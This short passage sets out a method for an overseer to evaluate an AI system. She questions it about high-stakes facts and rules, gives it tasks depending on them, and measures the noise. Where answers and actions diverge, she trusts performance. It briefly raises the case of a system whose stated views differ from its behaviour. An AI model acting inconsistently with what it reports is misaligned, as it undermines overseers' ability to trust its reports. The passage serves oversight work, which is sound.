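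An overseer who doesn't know which view is right can start with the facts and rules where a mistake by the system would do the most damage. For each one, she can ask the system about it, give the system a job that depends on it, and repeat both often enough to measure the noise. If the system's answers and actions disagree by more than the noise, she should judge its fitness for a job by how it does the job rather than by what it says.
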